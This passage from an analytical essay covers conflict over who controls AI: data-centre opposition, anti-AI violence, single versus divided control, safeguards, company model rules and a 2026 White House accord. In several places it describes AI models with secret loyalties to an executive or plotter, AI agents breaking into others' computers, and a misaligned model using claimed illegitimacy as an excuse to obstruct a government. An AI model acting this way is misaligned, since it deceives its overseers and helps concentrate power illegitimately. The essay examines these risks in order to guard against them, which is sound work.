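Far more people have taken part in disputes over data centres than in the one over Claude. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and some also need a lot of water for cooling. Residents worry about their bills, noise, farmland and wells, and they can object to the council that has to approve the building.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 American states in its first report. It estimated that between May 2024 and March 2025 these groups helped to block projects worth $18 billion and delay others worth $46 billion. Over the next three months, it counted another $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects. By the end of 2025 there were hundreds of groups in 42 states, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by The Soufan Center (2026), a security research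 organisation.

These sums are based on what developers said they would spend, and developers often propose the same data centre in several places before choosing one. A delayed project may still open a year later, and a project that local people oppose may fail for other reasons, such as a lack of power lines. The spread of opposition from 24 states to 42 is better evidence than these sums that it has grown.

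Some councils have rejected individual data centres, and others have temporarily suspended all new ones. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, suspended new data centres for a year. That same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to its expected water and electricity use. The developer then addressed the objection about water by switching to a cooling system that needs much less of it, but pursued the project outside the city's control, so the council could no longer act on the other objections.

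### What the polls measure

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. By the elections of November 2026, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. The two questions differed, so the figures can't show how quickly opinion changed between 2025 and 2026.

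People are less hostile to data centres than the number of local disputes suggests. In an August 2025 poll of registered voters by the news site Heatmap, 44 per cent said they would welcome a data centre near their home, and about as many were opposed. But councils hear mostly from people who feel strongly enough to attend a meeting, and mild supporters rarely do.

Polls provide little evidence about who people want to control AI systems. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 55 per cent of American adults wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. People who want to know whether software rejected their job application would agree with that, as would people who fear a dictatorship. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would trust the same AI system more or less if a company, a president or a court directed it.

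### Threats and violence

A few opponents have turned to violence. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. The attack followed a dispute over a proposed data centre in the city.

Four days later, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting fire to the gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. *Rising Anti-AI Sentiment Ignites Violent Attacks Against Tech Leaders, Local Officials* describes the criminal complaint, in which investigators attributed the attack to a fear that AI would cause human extinction. They said he was carrying a document that named other AI executives. Axios' *Sam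 Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reports that, within days, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards the same house.

Related incidents have occurred in other countries. On 3 April, police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old for allegedly preparing attacks inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology between 1978 and 1996. In Nepal, protesters set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu during demonstrations over corruption and unemployment, although The Soufan Center (2025) notes that it was not an AI facility.

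ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, says that calling these attacks a coordinated transnational campaign would be misleading. The known attackers had different aims, and some of the groups now named in reports about AI are much older than current AI systems. The German Vulkangruppe, which has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, began by attacking railways and power lines. Counting its attacks as opposition to AI would make anti-AI violence look more organised and longer established than it is.

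Researchers are still concerned that there will be more attacks. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), McCabe (2026) considers the question by looking at how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past. The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage told the Miami Herald that hostility to AI can attract the far right, the far left and environmental extremists at the same time. He expects attackers to turn to easier targets as executives hire bodyguards. A local councillor typically has a public home address and no protection, and may cast the deciding vote on a data centre. Attackers could also switch from guarded data centres to the power lines and substations that supply them.

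GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes online comments that sympathised with the attack on Altman's home. Such comments show that some people approve of violence, but very few who write them will ever plan an attack. GNET also warns against treating legitimate concerns about AI as a security threat. If police watched everyone who objected to a data centre, they would collect thousands of names and probably miss the one person preparing an arson attack. This monitoring would also give people who fear surveillance by AI a good reason to fear it more.

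### Four different grievances

The opponents of AI do not share one complaint, and a remedy that satisfies some of them would do nothing for others.

| Grievance | Where it appears | What might settle it | Does it concern who controls AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, water and noise | Council disputes such as Tucson's | Lower bills, different cooling, another site | Only locally |
| Jobs | Online calls to destroy data centres before they destroy livelihoods | New work or a secure income | Partly, because owners decide how to share the gains |
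| Extinction | The attack on Altman's home, Jacob Coxon's resignation | Slowing down every leading developer | Very little |
| Concentrated power | The dispute over surveillance, anger at tech leaders' political influence | Enforceable limits on whoever directs the systems | Yes |

*Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, sorts grievances about AI into three areas: the economic order, the power of states and institutions, and people's social and personal lives. These categories help explain why someone might turn against AI in general, but fear of extinction, the reported motive for the best-known attack, doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

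Someone who expects AI to kill everybody has little reason to care whether Altman or a president controls it. Someone who fears a dictator might even prefer more AI developers, as long as none became dominant, while a person worried about extinction would probably want fewer and slower ones. The two can still agree on some measures, such as outside inspections of AI companies.

People often have several motives at once. A farmer may oppose a data centre because she worries about her well, and become angrier when she learns that the council negotiated secretly with an unnamed company. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* links the recent attacks to distrust of government and to technology leaders' closeness to President Trump. These may have contributed, but the note in Indianapolis mentioned data centres, and the complaint against Altman's alleged attacker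 described extinction. The strongest evidence of conflict over control itself comes from the Anthropic case and from the backers' own battles, such as *Musk v. OpenAI* and the campaign spending of 2026.

The bargaining model fits the data centre disputes fairly well. A developer can pay for new power lines or use less water, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing than by fighting for a long time. Trust is harder because a town can refuse permission before construction but has much less influence afterwards. Residents who expect the developer to break its promises about jobs and bills have a reason to block a project that might have benefited them. Binding permit conditions with penalties would make an agreement easier to trust. The farm labourers in the Swing riots had no power to refuse permission for the machines, and broke them instead.

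Fear of extinction is much harder to bargain over. A company cannot compensate someone for a risk to everyone's life, and stopping on its own would leave its competitors free to continue. People who think the danger is close also have a reason to act immediately, as the Terrans do in De Garis's forecast. But burning a gate in San Francisco doesn't slow AI development, and killing an executive would leave the models, the chips and thousands of staff in place. People with this fear would gain more from an agreement that binds all the leading developers, and violence makes it harder to win the public support such an agreement would need.

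## One controller or many, and how control could be divided

An agreement that binds all the leading AI developers needs someone strong enough to enforce it, and the enforcer could become too powerful for anyone to check. Some people would accept that risk because they think advanced AI would be more dangerous under many independent controllers than under one.

### The case for a single controller

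The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) for a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and can block any threat to its supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, or even a set of shared norms that people reliably enforce. Bostrom argued that a singleton could prevent arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off.

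Bostrom gave a stronger reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (useful technologies) and grey ones (those that do both good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is unusually well protected. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery, a few murderous people could have destroyed many cities. Surviving that discovery would take policing that could stop almost any individual and a world authority that could stop any state. Bostrom did not recommend building such a system now, and he accepted that its surveillance could also help a tyrant.

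The profile by 80,000 Hours mainly warns against concentrated power, but it lists three ways a single controller could make AI safer. One is that a developer without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. A company three months ahead can spend at most three months on extra tests before it loses the lead, while a monopolist could spend years. But this benefit comes only after one project has won, and until then the prospect of a single permanent winner gives every competitor a reason to take bigger risks. A monopolist would also have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes.

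Limiting dangerous capabilities to fewer people should also reduce misuse. Suppose 100 organisations have an AI that can help design weapons, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of misusing it or letting someone steal it. The expected number of incidents over ten years is 100 × 0.001 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.01 if only one organisation has the AI. But a sole holder could do far more damage, since nobody else would have comparable AI for defence. On these numbers, a single holder is safer unless its misuse would be more than 100 times as harmful as a typical incident with many holders. A permanent dictatorship is easily 100 times worse than a cyberattack that closes some hospitals for a week, but hardly anything could be 100 times worse than an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people. The argument for limiting access is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for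 most of what AI can do.

Great powers could not fight each other if one country held all the power, but getting there is difficult because countries that expect to lose their independence have a reason to fight while they still can. A singleton built from shared rules might avoid this, since no country would have to surrender to another. The great powers would still have to agree on who enforces the rules and trust that enforcer after it became stronger than they were, which is another commitment problem.

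### The case against it

The people most willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish. Even a well-meaning ruler would have little reason to consider anyone else's interests once nobody could remove them from power. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, whose leaders had unchecked power over Cambodia and murdered a quarter of its people between 1975 and 1979.

A single ruler might govern well, but that would depend on the ruler's character, and people who had misjudged it would have no remedy. A ruler whose position was completely secure would have no practical need to censor or torture anyone, and AI might create so much wealth that the ruler could make everybody rich at little cost. Someone might even take control reluctantly, to end a reckless race.

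A single controller could also make a mistake permanent. The profile's example is the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming policy forever. Where several powers are independent, one can try something different and the others can see how it turns out. Supporters of central control can answer that divided power makes some mistakes harder to fix, because 200 governments may each wait for the others to stop polluting. This is a good answer for mistakes that everyone recognises, but it does not help when the controller thinks nothing is wrong.

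Fewer people in power would probably mean that fewer values and ways of life survive. But competition can reduce diversity too. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that unrestrained competition could eliminate art, play and other things people value if they did not help anyone compete, and suggested that a singleton could protect them. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about companies and states that must automate to keep up. A world authority with a few narrow powers could in principle limit harmful competition and leave everything else to local choice, although its leaders might exceed those powers.

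Concentrated power is also more valuable to capture, so people will fight harder for it. In the earlier example of six rival groups, life under a rival was worth nothing, so each group held back only if it thought the chance of a rival seizing power was below 40 per cent. If enforceable rights made life under a rival worth 50, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent, where holding back is worth 100 − 50 × 0.8 = 60, the same as trying to seize power. Advanced AI will be a huge prize whatever the constitution says, but the example suggests that protecting the losers can still prevent a scramble for it.

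The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations creates the fragility it is supposed to prevent. As AI gets cheaper to build, the restrictions become harder to enforce, and a society that relied on them would have few defences when they failed. If everybody depends on a few models, one flaw can also affect everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, preparing many people and institutions to limit the damage from misuse. For example, a request to an AI for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but email filters and banks can still stop the fraud.

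Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. It is less convincing against an engineered pandemic, which could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. Ordinary software flaws can also be slow to fix, as Project Glasswing showed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would leave time to build defences. But their case weakens if dangerous abilities arrive much faster. Even then, a government that restricted the most dangerous abilities would be unwise to assume that nobody else would ever get them.

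### Whom each safeguard restrains and strengthens

Most practical proposals lie somewhere between a single controller and unlimited access. A measure that weakens one potential ruler often helps another.

| Measure | Mainly restrains | Also strengthens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | AI companies | Officials, especially the executive | Officials may favour obedient companies |
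| Single national project | Company chiefs and spies | The head of state and the project's director | It removes domestic rivals |
| Public ownership | Private owners | Whoever controls the public's shares | The state may need taxpayers less |
| Several military suppliers | Any one supplier | The government as buyer | All suppliers may obey the same president |
| Wide access | Anyone who wants exclusive access | Opponents, inspectors and also criminals | It does not equalise compute |
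| Open-weight release | The developer | Users and rival developers | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Audits | Executives and engineers | The auditors and whoever appoints them | Hidden loyalties are hard to find |
| Whistleblower protection | Executives | Employees | AI may replace the employees |
| Antitrust law | Dominant companies | Competitors and customers | Cases are slow and may obstruct safety agreements |

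American oversight of frontier models had tightened by mid-2026 but was still voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But in August, Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews. Only participating companies would know the details, and smaller AI developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

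Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen. But if the whole framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials treat a cooperative company more gently than one that has criticised them. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. 80,000 Hours warns more generally that oversight could make a company's power grab harder and an official's easier. Giving Congress and the courts access to the same test results as officials would reduce this problem.

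A single national project would have fewer sites to guard against spies and would end the race among domestic companies. But it would also leave one chain of command in charge of the best AI, with no competitor able to check its work. Political oversight can become very weak under wartime secrecy. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945. A national project could prevent a coup by the head of a company, but it seems likely to increase the risk of one by a president.

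Public ownership could give citizens a share of AI's profits without putting development under one command. But a government with that income might depend less on taxpayers, as oil states did after nationalisation. Paying the money directly to citizens offers some protection. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut that year's payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. A dividend therefore gives people no control unless they can also vote out whoever tries to cut it.

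Buying military AI from several suppliers can raise the chance that some of it is compromised, while lowering the chance that most of it is. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of selling robots with a secret loyalty. An army with one supplier then has a 5 per cent chance that all its robots are compromised. With four equal suppliers that fail independently, the chance that at least a quarter of the robots are compromised rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, while the chance that three-quarters or more are compromised falls to about 0.05 per cent. Using four suppliers is therefore safer if the uncompromised robots would resist the others, but riskier if they would stand aside, as in Davidson's suggestion that a plotter might need only a tenth of the army's AI systems.

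Having more suppliers also makes it easier for the government to ignore one company's refusal. OpenAI announced its own military agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Contracts therefore need limits that apply to every supplier. 80,000 Hours suggests designing the contracts so that no single actor gains too much influence.

Wide access helps people outside the government and the leading companies keep up. The profile recommends sharing the best capabilities whenever this is safe, and suggests otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Congress could then use an AI as good as the president's to examine a proposed military contract. The profile also proposes building data centres in democracies other than the United States, so that no single government could switch off everyone's access. Releasing a model's weights spreads access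 more permanently than any of these measures, so it is a poor choice for abilities that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Audits are among the few measures that help against both human plotters and misaligned AI, because both might tamper with a model's goals. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found almost nothing when they could only question the finished models, so a serious audit would need the training data and records of who changed it. Employees can reveal what auditors are never shown, but they need legal protection. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But it defines those risks mainly by deaths and financial damage, so a warning that a model secretly favours its company's chief executive might not qualify.

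Antitrust law conflicts most directly with safety. It can prevent a merger that would leave one company in control, but it can also prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions. A waiver limited to safety tests and development pauses, with public records of the meetings, would be less dangerous than a general exemption, which companies could also use to fix prices or exclude newcomers.

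### Rules written for the models themselves

If AI replaces employees and soldiers, only the AI may be left to refuse an order. Companies have therefore begun adding rules about power to the documents they use to shape their models.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic writes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether someone's power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether they gained it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether they act openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

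OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. Keeping the second promise could leave one leading project instead of two, and OpenAI would decide whether the other project qualified. OpenAI's later Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, adds that "humanity should be in control" of how people use AI, and rules out using the models to erode participation in civic life.

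Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 focuses on keeping its models "under human control, and shaped by human direction", according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. They must not pursue goals of their own, give themselves more access or hide their actions from human auditors. If a task conflicts with the rules, a model should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The code takes priority over the policies of the organisation using the model, and those policies take priority over a user's instructions.

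"Humanity" and "human control" don't specify which humans are in charge. An army of robots that obeyed a president instantly and shut down on command would satisfy much of Microsoft's section on human control. Other constraints in the draft would rule out some of what a dictator might order, including persecution and mass surveillance of civilians. But a dictator could still do a lot of damage with orders that look like ordinary administration. In Hall's tests, models that refused openly authoritarian requests still wrote routine software for repression, which shows how hard it is to design rules for such cases.

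Giving models more freedom to judge their orders is also risky, because a model could obstruct an elected government it wrongly believed was illegitimate, and a misaligned model could claim to believe this as an excuse. Under Anthropic's compromise, Claude may refuse to take part but should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down or retrained. This limits the harm from a mistaken refusal, but it also means Anthropic could overcome a correct refusal by retraining the model.

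The companies can change all these rules. Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment and plans to publish a revised version by the end of 2026, for use in models developed from 2027. It had also consulted academic experts and members of the public, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. None of those people can veto the final text. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust that elects most of the board could in principle stop a change they disliked, but outsiders have no such right.

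Powerful customers may also get different rules. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Microsoft acknowledges that organisations working on national security may need capabilities that ordinary settings do not provide. These exceptions can be sensible, since an army cannot use a model that refuses to discuss weapons. But a rule against seizing power would matter most for armies and security agencies.

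80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law, which a company cannot rewrite by itself. A ruler who controlled the legislature could still change the law, but would usually have to do so in public. Companies could make their own rules harder to weaken by announcing changes in advance and requiring several people to approve them. They could also let an outside auditor confirm that each model's training matches the published rules.

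### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The accord commits each company that trains and deploys frontier models to four steps, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises:

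1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

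Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it is not legally binding. It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) notes that the accord also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

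The companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

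For now, AI companies mostly check themselves. Businesses also pay their own financial auditors, but the law sets accounting standards and punishes fraud. AI auditors who depend on the same six clients for most of their income would have less protection if they reported something embarrassing. Board committees will also vary in how independent they are, because a founder with a majority of the votes can usually replace the directors.

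The government's Super Intelligence Force is meeting the companies about the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). One vice chair, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo behind the company's blacklisting. Another, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. A third, Scott Kupor, told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves, and suggested that officials could verify compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The accord gives them no new power to do so, although existing product liability laws might help. Overseers who all answer to the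 president would also be a weak check on the president.

The accord may help to prevent accidents such as those of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, but it does much less to address concentrated power. Its opening text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". A model that secretly served its company's chief would be behaving as that person intended. An auditor with good access might still discover the secret loyalty, but none of the four steps specifically requires a search for hidden loyalties or limits what executives may order a model to do.

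Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies are among the largest owners of AI compute, and Microsoft also trains its own models.

The Center for AI Safety thinks the commitments add little to what leading companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The center considers the companies' agreement to meet regularly on safety standards potentially more important, because it might serve as the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. A court might disagree, however, because a document signed by the president does not change the antitrust laws. Congress could settle the matter, and according to the accord,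 its four steps may later become law.

### Could warnings encourage a power grab?

Warnings about power grabs might give someone the idea of attempting one. 80,000 Hours takes this risk seriously, and also worries that those who stand to gain from concentrated power may organise against safeguards once they hear about them, and that everyone else may start to fear that their rivals are plotting.

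Fear of rivals could prompt a coup attempt even if nobody learns more about how to stage one. In the example of six groups, suppose each group thinks that every rival has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power. The chance that at least one of the five rivals succeeds is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, which is low enough that every group stays out. If the groups read an alarming report and come to believe that each rival's chance is 10 per cent, the total rises to about 41 per cent, and every group has a reason to try to seize power first. This could happen even if the report were completely accurate.

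But people already know that AI could be used to seize power. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and OpenAI's founders discussed an AI dictatorship by email in the same month. Avoiding the subject in public would mainly leave voters, soldiers and legislators unaware of the danger, though they have the most to lose and the least time to study AI. Some of the best defences, such as requiring military AI to obey the law, also need public support long before a crisis.

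The profile recommends less hostile language and work that a plotter could not easily use. A method for auditing models gives a would-be dictator little help, but a detailed plan for taking over a particular army could help a lot. Warnings are also less likely to start a scramble if they come with safeguards that make any group's success look less likely. If a report raised fears to 10 per cent but led to inspections that everyone could see working, which brought fears back down to 5 per cent, the six groups would again have no reason to move first.
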